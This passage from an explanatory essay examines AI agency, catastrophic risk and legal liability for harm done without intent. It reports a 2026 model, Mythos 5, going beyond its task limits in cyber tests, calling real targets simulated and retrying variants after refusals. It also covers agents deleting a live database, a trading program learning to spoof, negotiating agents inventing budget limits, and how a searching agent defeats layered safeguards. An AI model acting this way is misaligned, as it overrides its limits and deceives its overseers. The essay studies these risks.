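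Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in studies of scheming. Many rely on anecdotes and lack proper control conditions. Few have a clear theory of what scheming is, and the studies describe their results in mental terms that the evidence does not support. Summerfield and colleagues recommend more rigorous research and do not argue that scheming is impossible.

The investigations of 2026 meet some of these complaints. They began with an anecdote but followed it with hundreds of runs on several models, and they compared edited transcripts with unedited ones. When the researchers began the research model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it always backed off. It did so in 14% of replays with a neutral opening and in none that began with a statement that the target was simulated. The investigators did not claim to have found scheming, because they found no hidden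 goal.

The mental terms are still open to challenge because much of the evidence consists of what the models wrote about themselves, and Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could verify it. Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in Mythos 5's internal activity, using a tool that translates this activity into words. The tool produced a description of something real in 19% of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation. But the tool's descriptions are sometimes false, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive, so no one has shown that Mythos 5 knew the truth and lied about it.

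Part of the behaviour may have a simpler explanation. The reminder about the limits of the task lost more than half of its effect within three steps, which suggests that the model tends to continue the pattern of its recent text. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". A model might also call its surroundings simulated out of habit, because they were simulated in much of its training. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on this ground in about 0.025% of its training episodes, usually in faulty tasks with no proper solution. The proportion is tiny and fell as training went on, so this origin is possible but not established.

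Training can at least weaken the tendency. Mythos 5's final training omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, partly because Anthropic suspected that they made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, a version trained with more such exercises scored 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

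Neither habit nor momentum easily explains why the bad arguments all supported the same conclusion, or why Mythos 5 looked for ways around a block. Both are easier to explain if we assume that the model was trying to finish its task, which is all that Dennett's intentional stance requires. Repeating the limits before every step would help distinguish the two explanations. It should stop nearly all of the attacks if momentum is the main cause, whereas a model determined to finish its task would start to find reasons why the limits did not apply, much as Mythos 5 found reasons why the maintainer was not real.

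## Whether removing agency would remove the danger

If a machine with a goal may look for ways around obstacles, one remedy is to build capable machines without goals. This would remove the danger only if every catastrophe required an agent. Critch and others deny this, but there is a serious argument that the worst outcomes do require one.

### Why the worst outcomes might need an agent

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contrasts a power-seeking agent with a nuclear meltdown. The agent would work against people trying to take away its power, whereas contamination from a meltdown is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up. A system that doesn't seek power can still do great harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't try to keep that power when people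 intervene. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people wouldn't notice and correct such a failure before it threatened humanity's whole future.

He focuses on systems that meet three conditions:

- *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans to reach an objective, using a model of the world.
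- *Strategic awareness* means that this model shows fairly accurately what the system would gain from power over people. Such a system could work out about as well as a person what would happen if it resisted being turned off.

A system without advanced capability may plan to seize power, but people can stop it, as they could have stopped ChaosGPT. A system that classifies proteins brilliantly but makes no plans has no use for power. AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world contains only a Go board and its plans cannot take its off switch into account. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars also plan without strategic awareness, though he says he has not investigated this.

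A system can meet the planning condition even if its goal lasts only as long as one task, and several programs that do not plan individually might form a planner together. A system that can only answer questions may also qualify if it chooses its answers to bring something about. But a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify unless it writes the plan to promote an objective of its own. A planner and a non-planner can therefore pass the same tests, as the two noughts-and-crosses programs do, which makes it hard to check whether a machine has no goals.

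Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, then raised this to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls the estimate highly unstable and says that one of the most likely ways such arguments could mislead is by relying on vague concepts like agency.

An argument from Sienicki and Sienicki also supports him. People live in so many different places and conditions that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. One explanation would be an agent that regarded the survivors as a threat and searched for them, which a fault would not cause a machine to do.

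But people can correct passive damage only if they have the time and the means. A nuclear war that began with a false alarm could do most of its damage within hours, even if no machine resisted repair. Gradual disempowerment would take decades, but it would weaken the people who would have to correct it. Carlsmith's contrast is therefore most convincing for failures that start small and leave society able to respond.

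### Three safeguards

Suppose that a waterworks has three safeguards against cutting off the town: a program that rejects dangerous commands, an alarm that calls an engineer, and a backup valve. Each fails on 1% of the occasions when the town needs it. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or once in a million occasions.

An agent that wants the town's water makes the failures depend on one another. If it gets past the program that rejects dangerous commands, it will then look for a weakness in the alarm. Suppose it still has a 1% chance of getting past the first safeguard, but an agent clever enough to do so has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others. The probability that all three fail is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400.

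A shared cause can also link the failures. If all three safeguards use the same electricity supply, and a power cut disables them on one occasion in a thousand, the probability that all three fail is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001.

The power cut accounts for 99.9% of this risk, and no agent is involved.

| What threatens the safeguards | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1 in 1,000,000 |
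| Independent faults and a shared cause | About 1 in 1,000 |
| A searching agent | 1 in 400 |
| A searching agent and a shared cause | About 1 in 286 |

At a waterworks that faces both an agent and power cuts, removing the agent lowers the risk by about 71%. The remaining risk is a thousand times what an engineer would calculate by assuming that the failures were independent. If the power cut happened on only one occasion in a million, removing the agent would eliminate more than 99.9% of the risk. How much removing agency improves safety therefore depends on how common shared causes of failure are. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that such causes may become more common if essential institutions come to rely on the same AI models and infrastructure.

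An agent can also learn from its failures, whereas a controller with a stuck sensor would just repeat its first action. Suppose that there are three safeguards and that one method in a hundred defeats each. Choosing a method for each at random would take a million attempts on average to defeat all three at once. An agent that could attack them one at a time, and keep each gain, would need about 100 attempts for each, or 300 in all.

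But search does not require an agent. Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs without planning. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because very few bacteria happen to resist all of them, whereas giving the drugs one after another lets resistance build up step by step. Carlsmith suggests that pathogens and computer viruses are more like a power-seeking AI than nuclear waste is, though he notes that both lack the relevant agency and intelligence. Planning makes a search much faster, but a process that only varies its attempts and keeps what works can also get round a safeguard. The company that kept whichever version of its website got more clicks was running such a process.

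### Tools and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for neglecting the difference between an agent and a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than any person but only displays them, so a driver who dislikes one can ask for another. Karnofsky thought a much more intelligent machine could work the same way. A tool and an agent would both calculate which action best achieves some result. The agent would then carry out the action, while the tool would explain it, list alternatives and leave the decision to a person.

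A tool at the waterworks might report that the cheapest way to fill the factory's tanks is to shut the town's valve, and the manager would reject the idea. The manager's review protects the town only if the report includes the effects on the town and the manager reads it. If one step in a 4,000-step plan would drain the reservoir, the manager might well approve the plan.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that users will not be content with tools, because having a person approve every step is slow and expensive. If a task has 1,000 steps, each taking the machine one second and a person 30 seconds to approve, a tool needs more than eight and a half hours and an agent needs 17 minutes. Branwen also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run will learn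 more from the same effort. The first prediction has held up well, as developers now sell agents that work for hours without human approval.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in which advanced AI would be a large collection of services, each performing a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and another develop new services. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could do for people, but none would need a long-term goal of its own.

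Carlsmith gives several reasons why an automated economy might rely less on agents. Many tasks, such as translation, do not seem to require planning, specialised systems may need less of it, and the risks of agents give companies a reason to avoid them. But he expects stronger pressure towards building agents. Planning helps with many of the tasks people want done, and the most efficient way to train a capable system may produce a planner even where a simpler system would do.

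Services can also combine to form an agent. Suppose the waterworks connects three services in a loop: one forecasts demand, one compares plans, and one operates the valves. Each does a limited job, but the combination chooses actions for their effects and switches to a different plan when someone blocks a pipe. To keep the benefit of Drexler's design, people would have to control the connections as well as the services.

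### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a more specific design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025). Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would explain the world without acting in it. Ordinary language models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then learn through rewards to complete tasks. A Scientist AI would instead learn to find theories that explain its data, and would have no persistent goals and no built-in awareness of its own situation. If this worked, the system could have Carlsmith's advanced capability without the other two conditions.

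The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories and judges how well each fits the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Instead of relying on the most likely theory, it averages over all of them. For a question about harm, the calculation is

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory),

where Σ means adding up the results for every theory.

Suppose that the waterworks asks whether it can safely shut the town's valve for a day. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that most households have full tanks, in which case the chance of serious harm is 0.1%. The other, with a probability of 10%, is that the tanks are empty, in which case the chance is 30%. The average is

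0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309,

or about 3%. If the waterworks forbids any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, the valve stays open. A system that considered only the likelier theory would have reported a chance of 0.1% and let the action through.

The Scientist AI would also try to explain why people write what they do, rather than believe or copy it. If someone writes on a website that the town has plenty of water, the system would accept as fact only that someone wrote this. The writer might know, might be guessing, or might want to sell the water.

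Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system to help human scientists, to study how to build safer AI, and as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea. The 2025 paper describes a research plan, not a finished system, and the plan faces several difficulties.

No computer can consider every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the calculation. The network might be confidently wrong, or might itself learn to pursue a goal. Predictions can also bring about what they predict, as when rumours that a bank will fail cause it to fail. Training that rewarded accuracy could therefore favour self-fulfilling forecasts, which would be a step towards steering the world. Developers could reduce this problem by asking for predictions of what would happen if nobody saw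 the answer, but such predictions are harder to check.

A guardrail would also have to withstand an agent that keeps trying different actions. If the guardrail wrongly approved one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that proposed 10,000 sufficiently different versions of an attack would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. In the replays of the 2026 cyber-test incident, Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal by trying a slightly different action. A guardrail would therefore be much safer if it stopped the agent altogether after repeated refusals.

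Finally, even if the design keeps goals out of a Scientist AI, anyone with access to it could turn it into an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat.

### People with goals and machines without them

A person can supply the goals and planning that a system lacks. The drug-design program that generated candidate chemical weapons had no goal of using them, but a terrorist might. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium. Its makers chose the target and planned the sabotage, which the worm carried out with no goals of its own. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that people can cause severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy, and that this misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended.

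Misuse also weakens the calculation about safeguards. Even if the machine were not an agent, human attackers would search for weaknesses too. If a billion people used a powerful tool and one in ten million wanted to commit mass murder with it, that would be 100 people. Some would learn from each refusal and share what they learned.

Human attackers have limits that an artificial agent might not. They have to sleep, can direct only so many machines at once, and may leave evidence when they recruit helpers or buy materials. Police and courts also have long experience with human attackers. A system without goals would not help its user hide unless the user asked. These advantages are real, but they may be small if the tool lets one person do what once took a large organisation.

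Harm can also come from people who trust a machine too much. If 200 towns asked the same system how to treat their water, one wrong answer could poison people in all of them, even if an engineer in each town had to approve the treatment. The engineers would not be independent safeguards if they all relied on that system. Karnofsky's tool leaves every decision to a person, so it is only as safe as that person's judgement. The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe could also overrule the machine, but did not prevent the fatal crash.

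How much danger would remain without agents depends partly on what counts as danger. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should cover every kind of harm from AI, including discrimination, loss of privacy and misinformation, instead of concentrating on future catastrophes. Most of these harms don't require an artificial agent, so safety researchers would still have plenty of work if people used AI only as a tool.

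### How experts rank the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which the experts answered the same questions anonymously in three rounds, from September to November 2025, and saw each other's answers and reasons between rounds. The experts estimated how much harm each risk would cause over the next five years, first if governments and companies carried on as usual and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

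"AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" was not among the five risks with the highest average severity. The table compares it with those five. A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
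| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The ranking depends heavily on the measure. The experts gave false information a higher average severity than AI pursuing its own goals, but a lower chance of catastrophe. Their answers fit the view that AI pursuing its own goals will probably do less harm in an ordinary year but could do more in the worst case. The five highest averages ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so small differences in rank mean little.

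The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned AI or a failure. Its top ranking therefore supports neither side of the dispute about agency. The high ranking of weapons and cyberattacks is clearer evidence that experts also fear machines that do what people tell them.

When Saeri and colleagues asked every expert to name the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Relying too much on AI came eighth, but it ranked 20th by severity. The two rankings may differ because all the experts named their top three worries, but they rated severity only in areas they said they knew well. For AI pursuing its own goals, 125 experts said they did.

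These figures are opinions, and they are probably high. Experts on a danger tend to give extreme outcomes larger probabilities than skilled general forecasters do, and people worried about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. A million deaths is also far from extinction, so the study does not test Carlsmith's claim about the worst outcomes. The experts answered before the cyber-test incidents of 2026, which might have changed some of their minds.

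The experts also disagreed about whether "goals" was the right word. Some thought that AI has no true goals, and one of them traced the harm to "human values imprinted into the model". Another expert thought this view defined agency in far too human terms. For example, a coding agent moving a company's data to a new system might draw up its own list of subtasks and delete part of the live database while working through them. That expert would say the agent was pursuing a goal that conflicted with a human one, even though the goal did not arise the way a person's would.

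The two sides could agree about everything that happened to the database and still disagree about the risk. Someone who takes "its own goals" to mean aims that no human gave the machine will think the risk is remote, while someone who includes subtasks will think it has already begun. The average of 17% probably combines answers based on both readings. Another participant expected the next five years to bring many narrow systems, rather than a single superintelligence or harmless tools. Each system would pursue a limited aim, such as raising profits or running a power grid, and do moderate damage when that aim was slightly wrong.

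## How people and courts judge harm done without intent

Experts disagree about whether a coding agent that deletes a live database is pursuing a goal of its own. Either way, the company that lost its data will want to know whom to blame, and a court may have to decide who pays. Psychologists have found that people often judge a machine differently from a person who does the same thing. Courts have been working out what people intended for centuries, but they have very little experience judging programs.

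### Intentions and outcomes

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues asked 5,904 people in the United States to judge short scenarios describing an action and its result. Each person was randomly assigned to read about either a human or a machine.

In one story, a tsunami threatens a town of 10,000. The decision-maker can save half the people for certain, or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. When the gamble failed, people judged an algorithm much more harshly than a politician, although they rated the two decisions as equally intentional. When the decision-maker chose the safe option, people judged both about equally. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people thought the politician had tried to do the right thing, but saw the algorithm as defective.

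In most of the stories, people thought the human had acted more intentionally than the machine. The exception was car accidents, where a pedestrian ran in front of a vehicle or a falling tree made it swerve. There, people ascribed more intention to a driverless car than to a human driver. They may have attributed the driver's accident to bad luck and the car's to an error. But people judged humans more harshly than machines for discriminating in hiring or school admissions, so they are not simply biased against machines.

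Hidalgo and colleagues summed up these judgements with the formula

W = c + aH + bI + dHI,

where W is how wrong the action seemed, H how harmful and I how intentional, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the answers. Going from no harm to extreme harm adds a + dI to the wrongness of an action.

| | Added wrongness if unintended | Added wrongness if fully intended |
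|---|---|---|
| Human action | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Machine action | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge "humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". People hold an accident against a machine about twice as much as against a person, but they hold deliberate harm slightly more against a person.

Intention matters in judgments of machines too, where it nearly doubles the effect of harm. Harm ratings alone explain more than 40% of the variation in how people judged both humans and machines, while intention ratings alone explain at most 2%. The researchers call one of their assumptions "heroic" because telling people that a machine acted changes how harmful and intentional the action seems, not only how wrong.

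People in an earlier experiment judged a version of the trolley problem in which a repairman or a repair robot could divert a runaway train from four miners towards one. They blamed the man for diverting the train and the robot for not diverting it. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people and found only a slight difference in the same direction, which could have been due to chance.

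People may judge machines and humans differently because they think their minds differ. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested this by changing how human-like a machine seemed. People judged the machine more like a human when it seemed better able to plan and act, but not when it seemed better able to feel. If this holds more widely, the public will blame capable AI agents much as it blames people, whether or not philosophers consider those agents conscious.

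### When a person and a machine share the driving

Other psychologists have studied whom people blame when a person and a machine share control of a car. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver who could step in. They then rated, on a 100-point scale, how much each driver was to blame for a pedestrian's death and how much each had caused it. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, whether it was the human or the machine.

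When a human and a machine both made a mistake, people blamed the human more, by about 17 points in each of the first two studies. They also blamed the machine less when a human was supposed to supervise it, rating the blame of the car or its maker at about 60, compared with 76 when the car was fully automated.

The crash in Tempe was of this kind, since both the car and its operator failed to act. The researchers worried that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers in such cases, and so put too little pressure on them to improve their cars. But when they showed realistic news articles to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap shrank to less than 3 points. An effect that small might disappear in a trial where lawyers for both sides explained what the machine had done.

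People seem to blame a machine less when they can blame a careless human instead. This would reconcile these results with those of Hidalgo and colleagues, who found people harsher towards driverless cars in accidents where the machine was alone and no human had made a mistake.

Companies may not get the same leniency. Hidalgo and colleagues also asked people about an advertisement that had caused outrage, and people held the company more responsible if an AI system had designed it than if a human employee had. A manager who replaces staff with software may therefore have fewer people to share the blame with.

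### The bad guy bias

The economist Robin Hanson argues that threats with a villain get more attention than equal threats without one, which he calls the *bad guy bias*. The formula for human actions fits this idea, since extreme harm adds nearly four times as much to how wrong an action seems when someone fully intended it. But this is only indirect evidence, because the formula doesn't measure how much attention or money a danger gets.

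Suppose poisoners and faulty valves would each kill 1,000 people a year through the water supply. A government without this bias would spend its next million dollars wherever it saved the most lives. It might still spend the money on stopping the poisoners, because they can adapt to safeguards and catching a few might deter the rest. Extra attention to people who intend harm is a bias only when it is more than reasons like these justify.

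If Hanson is right, public debate about AI will focus on hateful machines and wicked people, and neglect overloaded remote workers, badly chosen targets and governments that gradually stop needing their citizens. Campaigners who fear indifferent machines will be tempted to let audiences imagine that the machines are hostile. Sceptics will find it easy to dismiss the whole danger by arguing, as Searle did, that machines cannot feel malice.

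The size of a risk can't be inferred from the bias, because a popular fear may also be justified. People do pay attention to machines that fail without malice, as their harsh judgment of the tsunami algorithm shows. However, they judged it after reading about the deaths, whereas safety measures have to be in place before anyone dies.

### Rules that require intent

Many laws apply only to people who acted with a particular intent. The US ban on spoofing requires intent because honest traders also cancel orders, often when prices have moved, and only intent distinguishes them from cheats. Sarao's intent was fairly easy to establish because his program kept buyers from filling his orders.

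Now suppose a fund trains a program by rewarding it for profit. By trial and error, the program learns to place large sell orders, wait for the price to fall, cancel the orders and buy. Nobody at the fund suggested this or knows about it. Investigators could test the program in a simulated market where other traders can't see its orders. If it stopped placing them there, it was probably placing them to mislead other traders, and under Ward and colleagues' definition it intended to mislead them. But a court can only punish the fund or its staff, and none of them had that intent.

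The same gap can shield firms whose programs learn to collude. Legislators could close it by banning the conduct regardless of intent, but a ban on cancelling orders would also apply to honest traders.

### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a trading program "knew". Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program written mainly by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors. The program based its prices on other traders' orders. Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders.

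In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update a program that supplied most of the orders on the exchange. Orders became scarce, and B2C2's program began to offer ether at the fallback price. The shortage also led Quoine's system to calculate that two customers might be unable to repay their loans, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

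Quoine relied on the law of mistake, which lets a court set a contract aside if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew this, or in some cases should have known and behaved unconscionably. But the two programs had made these contracts while no human was watching, and programs of this kind don't know anything.

The majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so the judges reasoned that it could do only what he had programmed it to do. They asked whether he wrote it knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades.

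Boonen had wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought trades at the fallback price were unlikely and had not considered in detail how they might happen. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown. The judges thought that a man who had set a trap would not have sent that email. They upheld B2C2's claim for breach of contract, and added that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

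Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, dissented. His test was what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and their circumstances. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen did. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

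Mance's test is better suited to programs that learn, because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen what the program would do. The trial judge had already said that the law would have to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* applies that phrase to systems that can produce different outputs for the same input.

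But determinism is not quite the right dividing line, because a trained neural network can give the same answer every time and still surprise its makers. Samuel's checkers program surprised him when it found weights he had not chosen. The majority's test works when a programmer has chosen the behaviour in dispute. The fund's programmers never chose to spoof, so examining their intentions would show only that they wanted to make money.

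### Two proposals

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts largely stop looking for intent when AI causes harm. They compare an AI program to a legal agent, someone who acts on another's behalf, except that the program has no intentions. Where the law requires a human being to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of people who manage others' money, they would hold people who use AI for the job to the same higher standard.

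Ayres and Balkin's main argument concerns why the law requires intent. If people could be punished for every false statement about a politician, many would be afraid to speak, so American law protects those who did not know that a statement was false and were not reckless about it. A program has no freedom to protect and can't be frightened into silence. This is persuasive about the program, but the companies that build and run it might block harmless answers too if they faced a lawsuit for every error. Ayres and Balkin address this by requiring companies to take reasonable precautions rather than prevent every error.

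They would also let courts presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. A US Senate bill from December 2023 took a similar approach to financial AI. It would have removed the need to prove intent for breaches of securities law, but excused defendants who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breaches.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, keep the idea of intent but detach it from consciousness. They point out that courts already ascribe intent to corporations, which have no minds, and infer a person's intent from conduct. A court could do the same with an AI system for a particular legal purpose, and then hold the people or company behind it responsible. They suggest weighing five factors:

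- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, for example because children use it

To show that current systems can meet such a standard, they gave an AI agent the task of building a small web server and sabotaged its work in 50 trials. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that nobody had given them.

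The first two factors are close to Dennett's test for an agent. The fourth and fifth are not evidence of intention. A hurricane is hard to explain but has no intentions, and a valve that sticks in a hospital is no more purposeful than one that sticks in a factory. These two factors may justify making a company prove that it was careful, but calling the result "intent" could mislead a jury.

Gervais and Nay would not make AI systems legal persons, because an AI system can't be meaningfully punished and a company could shift blame onto it. They also would not find an AI guilty of a crime, but would ask whether the people who released it were reckless. Recklessness is becoming easier to prove, because after the published cyber-test incidents of 2026 a company can hardly claim it didn't know that an agent might go outside its limits.

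### The proposals applied to a spoofing program

Suppose the fund's program costs other traders $10 million. A monitor that looks for large orders cancelled within seconds would cost $200,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of such a loss from 5% to 1%. It would therefore prevent

0.04 × $10 million = $400,000

of expected losses a year, twice what it costs. A fund that went without it was probably careless. A fund that had the monitor may have been careful, even if the program learned to cancel its orders slowly enough to escape notice.

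| What happened | Ayres and Balkin's standard of care | Gervais and Nay's factors |
|---|---|---|
| The program learned to deceive, and the fund was careless | The fund is liable | The fund is liable |
| The program learned to deceive, although the fund was careful | The fund is probably not liable | The fund is probably liable in a civil case |
| A bug sent and cancelled orders, and the fund was careless | The fund is liable | The fund is not liable for spoofing, but may be for negligence |

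The proposals differ most when a careful fund's program deceives people. Gervais and Nay's factors mostly concern the program, which found the strategy on its own, kept to it despite the monitor and traded in a risky setting. Under Ayres and Balkin's standard, the court looks at the fund's conduct and finds no fault. The two proposals could lead to the same result if the court instead presumed that the program intended the foreseeable effects of its orders, since large false orders foreseeably mislead other traders.

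Ayres and Balkin's standard is easier to apply, because a court can compare a fund's precautions with those of other funds but would need experts to establish what a program was trying to do. But under their standard, the deceived traders bear the loss while the careful fund keeps the profit. A court could remedy this without deciding intent by making the fund hand over what the program gained.

### Recent rulings and laws

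In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a lawsuit against the makers of the chatbot service Character.AI to go ahead, without deciding whether they were liable. The suit concerned a 14-year-old boy who took his own life after becoming deeply attached to one of the service's chatbots. According to Gervais and Nay, the court asked whether the company's design choices had created an unreasonable risk, and did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. This early ruling is closer to Ayres and Balkin's approach, since the plaintiff did not have to argue that the chatbot meant any harm.

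California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. Under this law, the fund could not escape liability by blaming its program. But the other traders would still have to show that the fund had broken a law, and the ban on spoofing requires intent.
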